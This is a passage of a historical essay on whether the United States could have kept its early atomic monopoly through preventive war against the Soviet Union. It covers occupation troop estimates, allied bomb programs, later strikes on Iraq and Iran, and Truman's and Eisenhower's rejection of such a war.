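Ojserkis has the better case on whether the Soviet army could have taken West Germany, which was the question that mattered for a preventive war. If only a third of Pincher's 113 Soviet divisions had been at full strength, that would still have left about 38 against 17 Western divisions, which were also in poor condition. Soviet divisions were smaller than American ones, so the real advantage might have been less than two to one. That is far below the ratio in Pincher, but it was probably enough to take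 West Germany. Relying on horses would not have ruled out a fast campaign either, since the German army that defeated France in six weeks in 1940 also used them to move most of its supplies.

Evangelista's evidence casts more doubt on the later stages of the Soviet timetable. An army with few trucks and many incomplete divisions might have stalled at the Rhine or in eastern France, especially once its fuel ran short. The Allies might then have kept ports on the continent, which would have made their return much easier.

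The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Stalin's Cold War Military Machine* describes Stalin as keeping enough forces to hold Europe hostage while posing no immediate threat of war. An American atomic attack would have left him little reason to spare Europe.

### What a war to the end would have demanded

The planners did not estimate how long it would take to defeat the Soviet Union. Halfmoon covered only the first year of the war, which displeased the Joint Chiefs. The Second World War is a rough guide. The United States took 30 months after Pearl Harbor to land in Normandy, and the Allies took another 11 months to defeat Germany. By the end they had about 90 divisions in Western Europe, and most of the German army had been fighting the Soviet Union. In 1948 the United States Army had about ten divisions.

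| Stage | Rough length | Ground forces |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the army and secure the bases | 18–30 months | From about ten American divisions to at least 60 |
| Land and retake Western Europe | About a year | At least 90 Allied divisions |
| Advance to Moscow and the Urals | 12–18 months or more | Probably well over 100 |

The total is three and a half to five years. The last stage is the least certain. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with about 150 divisions and stopped just short of Moscow, and the reactor near Kyshtym was almost 900 miles farther east.

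Atomic bombing could have greatly shortened the war. By 1949 the United States was adding more than 100 bombs a year to its stockpile, and a Soviet army without fuel could not have defended a front from Norway to the Pyrenees for long. The Soviet government might have asked for terms within a year or two. But it would have held Western Europe and could have offered to withdraw in return for an end to the bombing. To end the Soviet atomic program, the United States would have had to refuse that offer and fight on until it could impose its own terms and send people in to enforce them.

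The Soviet atomic program could meanwhile have continued. The Harmon committee had no evidence that the attacks on the 70 cities would destroy any significant part of it. If the American stockpile grew steadily, it reached the 133 bombs Trojan required in about March 1949, when the Soviet reactor had been running for nine months. If war had begun then and the bombing had not disrupted work in the Urals, the Soviet Union could have had its own bomb within six months. It could then have attacked the crowded British ports from which the Allies would have had to launch their return to Europe.

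## What keeping the monopoly after a victory would have required

Even if the United States had won the war before the Soviet Union finished a bomb, Soviet physicists would still have had the design of the Nagasaki bomb and experience building a reactor, and Central Asia would still have had uranium. To keep the monopoly, the victors would have had to stop Russia, whoever governed it, from using any of this again.

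| Task | What the United States would have had to do | What could have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a settlement | Make a Russian government accept disarmament, or set up one that would | The government signs and cheats, or collapses and leaves nobody to carry out the terms |
| Seize plants and mines | Find and dismantle the reactor and factories, collect the uranium and plutonium, and control the mines | Workers hide the plutonium before the troops arrive |
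| Control the scientists | Identify them, then move, employ or watch them | Some disappear, and others train students |
| Inspect permanently | Search the whole country for new plants | Inspectors miss one, or a later government expels them |
| Stay ready to strike again | Keep bombers, bases and current target information for decades | A later president or an ally refuses to go to war |

The foreign mines would have been the easiest to take away, since the Soviet army would have had to leave Czechoslovakia and Saxony. Losing those mines would have removed most of the Soviet uranium supply. But at the output that American intelligence estimated for its domestic mines, the Soviet Union could still have filled a new 150-ton reactor every 14 to 21 months.

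Scientists would have been harder to control than mines. In November 1945 American soldiers in Japan destroyed five cyclotrons, a type of particle accelerator, and dumped the pieces at sea. American scientists protested that these were research instruments, and Secretary of War Patterson admitted that destroying them had been a mistake. Japanese physicists finished a new cyclotron in 1952.

### What American planners thought a victory could achieve

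In the summer of 1948 Forrestal asked for a statement of American aims toward the Soviet Union, because without one he could not decide how much to spend on the armed forces. Kennan's Policy Planning Staff at the State Department drafted the reply, the National Security Council's *NSC 20/1* (1948). Its last part covered what the United States should seek if war came.

Kennan's staff concluded that even after a victory the United States would have to negotiate a settlement, and could not expect the "total assertion of our will" it had attempted in Germany and Japan. They did not think it feasible to occupy the whole Soviet Union, because of its size, population, many languages and lack of local authorities to work through. They also thought unconditional surrender unlikely, because Soviet leaders could keep control of a shrinking territory almost to the end, as the Nazis had.

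If the Soviet government survived with most of its territory, *NSC 20/1* proposed to demand four things:

- the surrender of military equipment and the evacuation of key areas, to leave the country militarily helpless for a long time
- considerable economic dependence on the outside world
- freedom for the Baltic states and self-government for Ukraine within a federation
- an end to the barriers against foreign ideas and visitors

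The planners' model was the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, which Germany imposed on the new Soviet government in March 1918. They noted that the Soviets had signed it intending to break it when they could, and that it had worked only because Germany was so much stronger. The treaty lasted eight months, until Germany lost the war in the west. Even while fighting there, Germany kept roughly a million soldiers in the east to hold its gains from the treaty.

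Kennan's staff wanted similar limits on a friendly, non-communist Russia, though imposed more tactfully. They advised against choosing the new rulers or purging former Communists. They expected the Communist Party to go underground and fight as partisans if the Soviet army withdrew, and the United States would then give arms and support to whatever local authority opposed the partisans.

In November 1948 Truman approved the conclusions of NSC 20/4, a shorter National Security Council paper based partly on this work and titled *U.S. Objectives With Respect to the USSR To Counter Soviet Threats*. It dropped any "predetermined requirement for unconditional surrender" and sought to ensure that no Russian government could wage aggressive war. It also warned against early commitments to administer enemy territory.

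Neither paper listed an end to the Soviet atomic program among its war aims. Disarming the Soviet army would have been easier to check, since tanks and airfields are hard to hide, but a country with a small army can still build a bomb. Opening the country to foreigners would have helped more, because travelers might have reported a large guarded building site in the Urals. But preserving the monopoly would have required much more control over Russia than Truman's advisers thought the United States could get.

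### How many soldiers an occupation would have taken

The table gives a rough idea of how many soldiers an occupation would have needed. It applies the ratios of soldiers to civilians in occupied Germany and Japan to the Soviet Union, which had about 175 million people in 1948. The Constabulary was a mobile police force that the Army set up in the American zone of Germany.

| Occupation | American troops | Population | Troops per 1,000 people | Same ratio in the Soviet Union |
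|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Constabulary in Germany, 1946 | 38,000 | 17 million | 2.2 | 390,000 |
| Japan, end of 1945 | 350,000 | 72 million | 4.9 | 850,000 |
| All American troops in Germany, end of 1946 | 200,000 | 17 million | 11.8 | 2.1 million |

In early 1948 the United States Army had about 550,000 soldiers, many of them already in Germany and Japan. Even the Constabulary's ratio would have required most of the Army, and the ratio in Japan would have required more soldiers than the Army had. Allies could have shared the work, but Western Europe would have been recovering from a second invasion.

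The estimates are probably too low for a full occupation. In Japan the emperor told his people to accept defeat, and the Americans governed through Japanese ministries. Germany had surrendered completely, and the United States shared the occupation with Britain, France and the Soviet Union. A Soviet population that had just suffered atomic bombing might have resisted for years. The Soviet Union was also about 60 times the size of Japan, so occupying it with as many soldiers per square kilometer would have taken about 21 million, although most of Siberia would not have needed patrols.

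Guarding only the atomic sites would have taken far fewer troops. If there were 30 plants and mines, with 3,000 soldiers at each and another 90,000 protecting the railways that supplied them, the total would be 180,000. But these troops would have guarded only the sites the Americans already knew about, and anyone building a secret reactor would have put it somewhere else.

The public probably would not have supported a long occupation either. Only two years after the Second World War, Kennan's staff wrote in *Résumé of World Situation* that continuing to occupy Japan and parts of Germany and Austria was becoming "increasingly more difficult". After the First World War, the victors had lost interest in policing Germany in less than a decade. Their military inspectors left in 1927, after years of German evasion. When Hitler openly rearmed in 1935 and sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland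 a year later, Britain and France did not fight.

Germany and Japan did not build atomic bombs after 1945, although both later had the industry and the scientists to do so. By then the occupations had long been over. Both countries relied on American protection, which made their own bombs less necessary, and they risked losing it if they built them. A defeated Russia would have had less reason to accept such an arrangement, because it would have most needed protection from the United States.

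### How often the United States might have had to strike again

A determined Russian government working at the pace of the first Soviet reactor and bomb could have made a new attempt at a weapon roughly every three years. If it had done so for 30 years, the United States would have had to discover and stop ten attempts in a row.

| Chance of stopping each attempt | Chance of stopping all ten |
|---:|---:|
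| 95 percent | 60 percent |
| 90 percent | 35 percent |
| 80 percent | 11 percent |

To have an even chance of keeping the monopoly for 30 years, the United States would have needed about a 93 percent chance of stopping each attempt. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they would not have been. Each failure might have discouraged the Russians from trying again, or taught them how to hide the next reactor better.

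Inspectors would have had a better chance of finding violations after a victory than under the 1946 plan for international control, because the victors could have demanded access to any site. But the inspectors could not have punished a violation themselves. For thirty years, or at least seven presidential terms, every president would have had to be willing to bomb Russia again over evidence that might be ambiguous.

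### Britain, France and the limits of pressure on allies

A lasting monopoly would have required stopping America's allies, who also wanted bombs, as well as disarming the Soviet Union. In October 1946 the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told his colleagues that Britain had to have a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". He had come from a difficult conversation with the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, and did not want his successors spoken to in the same way. A small group of ministers secretly approved the bomb in January 1947, and Britain tested it in October 1952.

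The United States could put pressure on Britain, which had borrowed $3.75 billion from it in 1946 and depended on Marshall Plan aid from 1948. Some senators wanted to use that aid as leverage in atomic negotiations. In the agreement of January 1948, Britain gave up its right to be consulted about using the bomb and let the United States have the Congo's uranium for two years, but it kept its own atomic program. If the Americans had insisted that Britain end it, they would have risked losing the airfields from which they planned to bomb the Soviet Union.

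The United States might have done better by offering Britain a deal. In talks that began in 1949, American negotiators proposed to make bombs for both countries in the United States and keep some of them in Britain, if Britain moved most of its weapons work there. The arrest of Fuchs in February 1950 ended any chance that Congress would agree. Even if the talks had succeeded, Britain would have wanted some say over the bombs on its soil, so keeping the monopoly would have meant sharing control of part of the arsenal.

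France was harder to buy off or to stop. French prospectors found good uranium deposits in central France in 1948, and the country's first reactor started up that December. In 1956 American financial pressure helped force Britain and France to withdraw from the Suez Canal, which they had invaded after Egypt nationalized it. Many French politicians concluded that they could not rely on the United States, and support for a French bomb grew. France tested one in February 1960.

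American pressure later succeeded against weaker allies. South Korea canceled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium in 1976, and Taiwan closed its main research reactor in 1988. Both depended on the United States for their defense and could not easily find another protector. Britain and France also depended on American protection, but they were more valuable as allies and had scientists who could build a bomb without help. China, which tested a bomb in 1964, was not an ally. Even if the United States had completely disarmed the Soviet Union, it would still have had to stop the British, French and Chinese programs, all in less than 20 years.

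### A world government as the holder of the bomb

Some people wanted a world government to hold the monopoly instead. Albert Einstein proposed this in *Atomic War or Peace*, published in the *Atlantic Monthly* in November 1945. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain would found the government and hand over all their military forces to it, and the United States would give it the secret of the bomb. Russell similarly argued in *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War* (1946) that only an international government with a "monopoly of serious armed force" could permanently prevent great wars.

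A world government could have solved some of the problems of an American monopoly. Britain and France might have found it less humiliating to give up their bombs if the United States gave up its own. Russians might have accepted inspectors more readily from an organization in which they had a vote than from a country that had bombed them.

The main objection was that nobody could have stopped such a government if it abused its power. When several states are armed, people in one can hope for help from another, but a world government with the only bombs would have no rival. If a dictator or a small group took it over, their rule might last a very long time. Einstein said he feared "the tyranny of a world government", but he feared another war more.

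Safeguards against a dictator would have weakened the government's ability to enforce the monopoly. If each founding country had to approve any use of the bomb, for example, a dictator could not use it alone, but a founder could also block action against its own secret bomb program, the same problem the veto raised in the Baruch negotiations. A government able to overrule the United States or the Soviet Union would have had to be stronger than either, and neither was likely to help create it.

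The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr raised a different objection in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949). He argued that governments cannot create a community by decree and have only a limited ability to hold one together. The United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other enough to agree on inspections, so they would hardly have trusted each other with a common army. Russell answered that the West might have to impose a world government by threatening war. That government would have started with a resentful Russia, and occupying and inspecting the country would have been much the same task as after an American victory.

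### Iraq after 1981 and after 1991

Later attempts to stop bomb programs by force targeted much weaker countries than the Soviet Union. On June 7, 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started running. Iraq never replaced the reactor, but *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, argues that the attack turned a drifting program into a serious and secret one. Dan Reiter, another political scientist, reports that the program grew from about 400 people to 7,000. Iraqi engineers switched from pursuing plutonium to enriching uranium, partly with the magnetic method that the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge.

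Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, nine years after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor. How much of that delay was due to the attack is unclear, because French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching the reactor, and Iraq could not easily have made plutonium there without being caught.

In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft bombed Iraq for about six weeks. Planners had only two nuclear sites on their target list when the war began, but inspectors later found more than 20. An embargo gave Iraq a reason to cooperate with the inspectors, who dismantled most of the enrichment program within about two years despite Iraqi obstruction.

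The inspectors left in December 1998, just before another round of American and British bombing, and returned only in November 2002. After the United States invaded Iraq the following March, a team of more than 1,000 people searched the country. They concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

Inspection, sanctions and the threat of force had therefore worked for 12 years. But the American government did not believe this, partly because Iraq had hidden so much before 1991, and went to war over a program that no longer existed. If Russia had had the same history of concealment, every president would have faced this problem in a country about 50 times the size of Iraq.

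A single strike has sometimes been enough to stop a nuclear program. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help, and Syria never rebuilt it. Syria had few nuclear experts of its own, and from 2011 it was in a civil war. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had built its reactor with its own engineers and could have built another.

### The strikes on Iran since 2025

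In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three uranium enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). A second war began on February 28, 2026, and attackers hit nuclear facilities again (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). One of Trump's stated aims was to ensure that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon. *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026) reviews the results.

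The bombing damaged the plants much more than it reduced the uncertainty about the uranium. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) gives the International Atomic Energy Agency's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium as 440.9 kilograms, from June 13, 2025. The agency can no longer establish how much there is or where. This uranium is enriched to 60 percent, so most of the work of making it suitable for a bomb is already done. About 42 kilograms would be enough for one bomb after further enrichment:

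440.9 ÷ 42 = about 10 bombs

Experts still gave that figure in August 2026, after five months of renewed strikes (Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026)). Ynet also reported, in Hebrew, that American intelligence assessed that Iran could still reach the large store at Isfahan, and that experts warned it could build a bomb in less than a year.

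The attacks also stopped inspectors from visiting a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the agency about the plant on June 12, 2025, and the bombing began on June 13, the day inspectors planned to visit. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since the first strikes. In the quarter before the agency's November board meeting, inspectors inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, as Murphy reports.

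More bombing looked unlikely to restore their access. In July 2026 American intelligence analysts judged that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, and described the two countries as stuck in an "indefinite limbo between peace and war" (Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026)). By late August the war was draining American military stocks and political support, according to Ben Ari's *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026). In September a new report raised alarm about another site, Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike (Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026)).

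The strikes have probably delayed an Iranian bomb, since enrichment plants take time to replace, but nobody can measure the delay without inspectors. Israel and the United States had satellites, precise weapons and years of inspection records to help them choose targets. An American president trying to keep Russia disarmed in 1950 would have had none of these, and a Russian government would have needed to hide only about six kilograms of plutonium for each bomb.

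## Why the Truman administration rejected preventive war

An attack on the Soviet Union would probably have led to Western Europe losing its freedom and delayed the Soviet bomb by only a few years. But the Truman administration did not reject preventive war on the basis of this reasoning. There is no sign that Truman requested a plan for preventive war during the monopoly, and his officers' war plans assumed that the Soviet Union would attack first. Some officials still argued for striking first, and in 1947 a version of their argument reached the White House.

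### The Crossroads report

After the atomic tests at Bikini in July 1946 (Operation Crossroads), a board under Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, evaluated the results for the Joint Chiefs. In its final report, which Gentile dates to December 1947, the board warned that atomic bombs, together with biological and chemical weapons, could depopulate vast areas. Since an enemy might use them without warning, the board wanted the country to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression". It thought offensive measures were the only generally effective defense, and that the United States had to be ready to take them before an enemy could do significant damage.

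The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider the change. They bracketed the paragraphs about striking first and wrote in a cover letter that this was a political decision for the commander in chief. Forrestal attached his own letter explaining what the paragraphs would involve. Congress would redefine aggression and "incipient attack", and the president would have a duty, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic retaliation to prevent or hinder an atomic attack on the United States.

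Gentile thinks Forrestal used the word "retaliation" to avoid fully endorsing preventive war, and that the letter still implied a surprise attack. Whether the proposal amounted to preventive war depends on what Congress would have counted as an incipient attack. If the law had covered only bombers preparing to take off, it would have authorized preemption. If it had covered building atomic bombs, Truman might have had a duty to attack as early as June 1947, when American analysts concluded that the Soviet Union was building reactors. Congress never passed such a law.

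The Joint Chiefs had been moving in this direction since February 1947, when they wrote a memorandum on mobilizing industry. They feared that a surprise attack would leave no time to convert factories to war production. If there was so little warning, they wrote, the United States would have to recognize early that war was "practically at hand" and that entering it early would bring important military advantages.

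### Officers and advisers who favored striking first

Groves had put the case more bluntly in a memorandum of January 1946. He wrote that a truly realistic United States would let only firm and trusted allies make atomic weapons, and would destroy any other country's capacity to make them before that country became a threat. But he thought Americans were too idealistic to do this.

According to Gentile, Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had advised the Crossroads board, strongly advocated preventive war in a secret memorandum of April 1948. He had no objection to attacking Moscow with atomic bombs. But in October 1949, when the Navy was fighting the Air Force over money for bombers, Ofstie told Congress that strategic bombing was "morally wrong", which suggests that an officer's view of atomic war could depend on which service would fight it.

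Orvil Anderson was the main advocate of preventive war in the Air Force. He was the primary author of a 1947 government report on the air war against Japan, which argued that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force intended to destroy the United States. By that reasoning, destroying the force first would be self-defense. The Soviet government could have used the same argument to justify attacking American atomic bombers. Time reported that Anderson, as commandant of the Air War College, privately lectured officers for three or four hours at a time on the advisability of an atomic attack on the Soviet Union.

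The most detailed argument came after the monopoly had ended. In April 1950 Air Force commanders met in Puerto Rico to discuss the war plan Offtackle. Two days later Kenney (1950), the general in charge of the Air University, wrote to Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff. He thought waiting for a Soviet attack would mean losing Europe, very probably including Britain, and that a second Normandy landing was almost inconceivable. He also thought Soviet bombers might destroy so much in the first week of a war that Americans would demand peace. He concluded that the United States should "take the offensive as soon as possible". He wrote that this would not be preventive war, because the two countries were already at war.

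Kenney insisted on planning for the worst possibilities and warned that the Soviet Union might have 300 atomic bombs by the middle of 1952. The Natural Resources Defense Council later estimated that the Soviet Union had about 50 at the end of that year. His letter probably had little effect, because Vandenberg had removed him from the Strategic Air Command for poor performance. Vandenberg also had doubts about atomic bombing. According to Burr, he asked at the conference what good it would do to knock out Soviet industry if the Soviet army overran Europe.

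John von Neumann, who had helped design the plutonium bomb and advised the armed forces, also favored preventive war. His remark about bombing the Soviet Union today instead of tomorrow comes from a 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine, so the exact words are uncertain. But at a Senate hearing in 1955 he described himself as more militaristic than most people, and the Senate confirmed him as an atomic energy commissioner. There is little sign that he ever proposed preventive war to Truman.

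Scholars disagree about how much this advocacy mattered. Blackwell notes that Quester counted few public advocates, and the Office of Net Assessment study finds that most officials dismissed the idea out of hand. The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger than many scholars realized. In a set of reviews of Trachtenberg's essays, *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012), Richard Betts praises Trachtenberg for admitting that his research had changed his mind about this. Betts also complains that Trachtenberg gives too little weight to the difference between preventive and preemptive war.

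The number of people who advocated preventive war depends on whether supporters of preemption are included. Gentile treats the Crossroads report as advocacy of preventive war, although much of it concerned an imminent enemy attack. The Office of Net Assessment lists Curtis LeMay among the advocates, but LeMay distinguished preventive war from preemption and favored preemption. Counting only people who wanted to start a war when no attack was imminent leaves a shorter list, mostly of officers who did not make policy.

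### How Matthews and Anderson forced a public answer

On August 25, 1950, two months after North Korea invaded South Korea, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews gave a speech at the Boston Navy Yard. He said the United States should be willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department promptly disowned the speech.

When a reporter from the *Montgomery Advertiser* asked Anderson about his lectures a few days later, he said, "I don't advocate preventive war, I advocate the shedding of illusions." He argued that Stalin had already declared his intention to destroy the United States, so Americans had to act for the sake of civilization. He thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilization. Vandenberg suspended him and said the Air Force was primarily "an instrument for peace". Anderson later admitted that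 he had made up the number of Soviet "A-bomb nests". He next commanded a training wing in Texas for aircraft mechanics and other ground crew.

Truman answered on September 1 in a broadcast about Korea, calling preventive war "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries" (Truman, 1950, *Radio and Television Report to the American People*). Time interpreted the remark as a public correction of Matthews.

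The administration seems to have objected mainly to open advocacy of preventive war. Anderson had given his lectures for years before he lost his post for repeating them to a newspaper, and Matthews remained navy secretary until 1951. Truman also had practical reasons to reject preventive war publicly. In the same broadcast he welcomed offers of troops from other countries and urged the Chinese not to enter the Korean War. Talk of attacking the Soviet Union could have frightened off the allies and provoked China. The broadcast therefore shows what Truman wanted other governments to believe, but it is weaker evidence of why he opposed preventive war himself.

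The public was interested in preventive war but did not favor it. In a 1950 article on the arguments for and against, Time wrote that people were still talking about the subject even after Truman had curbed official discussion. The magazine pointed out that Anderson could hardly have destroyed the bombs the Soviet Union had already made and hidden. Gallup polls in the early 1950s found only small minorities in favor of attacking first. Kenney complained to Vandenberg that the public was becoming apathetic and needed educating.

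### The reasoning of NSC-68

In April 1950 officials from the State and Defense Departments completed *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council review of American strategy. Paul Nitze, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, was the principal drafter. *NSC 68* compared four courses of action: continuing existing policies, withdrawing into isolation, going to war, and building up military and economic strength much faster.

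Nitze's group took the case for preventive war more seriously than Truman did in public. Supporters of such a war argued that democracies might never mobilize against the Soviet Union except in a war. The group called this "a powerful argument in the light of history" but thought the objections outweighed it.

The Truman administration's military objection to preventive war was that the United States could attack effectively only with atomic bombs, which would not make the Soviet government surrender. The Soviet Union could still take most or all of Europe and Asia. A long war would follow, in which Western Europe would lose its free institutions and much of its ability to recover.

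NSC-68 also objected to preventive war on moral and political grounds. Americans would probably support the war once it began, but responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". Many would doubt that their government had honestly tried to find a peaceful settlement. Western Europeans would doubt it even more, particularly after Soviet occupiers had killed the most outspoken opponents of communism. The United States would then have to build a new international order with people who blamed it for the war.

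NSC 68 rejected preventive war but accepted preemption. If a Soviet attack was on its way or about to begin, it called for American forces to strike before the Soviet blow landed, if possible.

The military objection could have weakened as the United States made more bombs and its allies raised more divisions. The moral objection did not depend on the balance of forces, and the officials insisted that it was just as important even though it could not be measured. But they wrote NSC 68 to win support for an expensive military buildup, and including war and isolation as unattractive alternatives helped their case. They gave preventive war only a few paragraphs. Truman did not approve NSC 68 until September 1950, after the Korean War had made the spending easier to justify.

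### Truman's aversion to the bomb

Truman wrote in his memoirs that it was foolish to think war could stop war, and that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". Gentile warns that Truman was looking back through ideas about deterrence that developed after 1950, whereas the planners of the late 1940s had wanted to win a war. This is a fair criticism of the memoirs as a guide to military planning, but planning to win a war does not imply an intention to start one. There is also better evidence than the memoirs of what Truman thought at the time.

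*The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) argues that Truman was deeply hostile to atomic weapons and may have been the most anti-nuclear American president of the twentieth century. According to *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein thinks Truman wrongly believed that Hiroshima was a military base, not a city full of civilians. The bombing of Nagasaki seems to have surprised Truman. The next day he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission and told his cabinet he did not want to kill another 100,000 people.

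Truman then tried to keep the bombs out of military hands. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission held the stockpile, and in July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, Forrestal asked Truman to transfer it to the armed forces. Lilienthal's diary records that Truman told the meeting the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people. He refused the request. In *The Burden of the Bomb*, Lauder quotes Wellerstein's conclusion that Truman kept control of the weapons to make sure nobody used them again.

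Civilian custody meant that a general who wanted to start an atomic war would first have had to obtain the bombs from another agency, but it could not have restrained a president. Truman gave up part of the arrangement in April 1951, when he transferred nine bombs to the Air Force during the Korean War. Wellerstein interprets this as an unspoken bargain with the military leadership, whose support Truman needed to dismiss General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea.

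Despite his revulsion, Truman was willing to use the bomb in some circumstances. Forrestal recorded in September 1948 that Truman prayed he would never have to make such a decision but would make it if necessary. In a private note of January 1952, angry about the stalled talks in Korea, Truman imagined giving the Soviet Union a ten-day ultimatum and destroying Moscow and other cities in an all-out war. The idea could tempt him, but he seems to have been venting. He never sent the ultimatum, and in his official decisions he consistently rejected preventive war.

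Ross finds Wellerstein's account of 1945 to 1950, the years that matter most for the monopoly, solid but brisker than his chapters on Hiroshima and Korea. Even so, Truman's remarks of August 1945 and July 1948 are stronger evidence than his 1950 broadcast because he made them in private.

### Eisenhower and the end of the window

Each year after 1949, the United States could do far more damage to the Soviet Union, but it also had more to fear from Soviet retaliation. The table compares official figures for the American stockpile each June with the Natural Resources Defense Council's estimates of the Soviet stockpile each December.

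| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs | What advocates proposed | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | The Crossroads board wants to redefine aggression | Congress passes no such law |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | Kenney, Matthews and Anderson favor striking first | Truman publicly rejects preventive war |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 | The Doolittle committee suggests an ultimatum | Eisenhower does not adopt it |
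| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 | A Joint Chiefs study group suggests provoking a war | Eisenhower rejects preventive war |

American intelligence saw the change coming. The CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* (1950) predicted 100 Soviet bombs during 1953 and 200 between mid-1954 and the end of 1955. Both figures were close to the later estimates. The armed services had calculated what such numbers could do if the bombs reached selected American targets:

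- 10 to 50 bombs would seriously hamper mobilization and delay or reduce American atomic retaliation.
- 50 to 125 would prevent the United States from launching its atomic offensive immediately.
- Up to 200 might destroy its ability to wage offensive war.

The CIA noted that nobody had realistically estimated how many bombs Soviet aircraft could deliver, and it doubted that the Soviet copy of the B-29 could get through alert defenses. The intelligence branches of the State Department and all three services dissented from parts of the CIA's estimate. But even if only some Soviet bombers got through, a few bombs on New York or Washington would have been enough to make an American attack look like a terrible mistake.

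In 1953, Dwight Eisenhower's first year as president, a committee under James Doolittle, a retired Air Force general, recommended giving the Soviet Union two years to come to terms or face attack. Gilbert, in *Preempt or Prevent*, recalls reading about the proposal with alarm. In September Eisenhower himself raised the possibility of preventive war in a memorandum to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He feared that the cost of keeping up with the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States into war or dictatorship. If so, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best moment.

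Eisenhower moved away from the idea of preventive war over the following year. In the spring of 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, objected that this was contrary to the country's principles. In June Eisenhower asked senior officers what they would do with a victory that left the land from the Elbe to Vladivostok ruined, starving and without a government. In August he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war, and around the end of the year he approved a policy paper that formally rejected it. Preemption, however, remained in American war plans into the 1960s.

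### Which explanation fits best

Historians have offered several explanations for American restraint. *War for Peace* (Buhite and Hamel, 1990) covers 1945 to 1955. The longer period helps in comparing the explanations, because the stockpile, the Soviet threat and the president all changed while the policy stayed the same.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favor it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
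| Moral and political norms | Leaders refuse in private even when they expect to win | Leaders seriously plan an unprovoked attack |
| War weariness and demobilization | Interest grows once the public accepts another war | Leaders still refuse after the army has grown again |
| Military weakness | Leaders ask for a stronger force so that they can attack | Leaders refuse once they have enough bombs |
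| Fear for Europe | Leaders cite the Soviet army as the main obstacle | Leaders refuse when Europe is safe |
| Belief that the monopoly would last | Leaders reconsider as soon as they learn of the Soviet bomb | The Soviet test makes no difference |

War weariness explains the rejection of preventive war much better in 1946, when American soldiers overseas demonstrated to be sent home, than in 1950. By 1950 Americans were willing to fight again, at least after someone else had attacked. Truman sent five divisions to Korea that year in less than eight weeks and planned to nearly double the armed forces.

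The shortage of bombs would have been a sufficient reason not to attack before 1949. But the Office of Net Assessment study asks why the administration did not put more resources into the bomb program if it wanted the option of a preventive war. The same question applies to the weakness of the Army. If officials did not hurry because of the mistaken forecasts, then the forecasts explain much of the military weakness, and the two should not count as separate causes.

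Forecasts of a long monopoly cannot explain why Truman still rejected preventive war after he learned of the Soviet test in September 1949. The American stockpile was approaching 200 bombs, and the Soviet Union had almost none. If he had held back only because he expected the monopoly to last, he now had reason to reconsider. The news made preventive war a more urgent subject, and Nitze's group formally considered it within seven months. But Truman responded by speeding up work on the hydrogen bomb and later by rearming.

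Fear for Europe is harder to rule out as a reason, because Western Europe was never safe from the Soviet army in these years. Vandenberg and Nitze's group both cited the danger. The allies were also afraid of what Washington might do. When Truman told reporters in November 1950 that using the atomic bomb in Korea was under active consideration, Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington within days. Burr writes that British officials still worried in July 1952 that a rash American action might start a war. American bombers needed allied airfields, so even a president with no moral objection to preventive war would have had to fear losing the allies.

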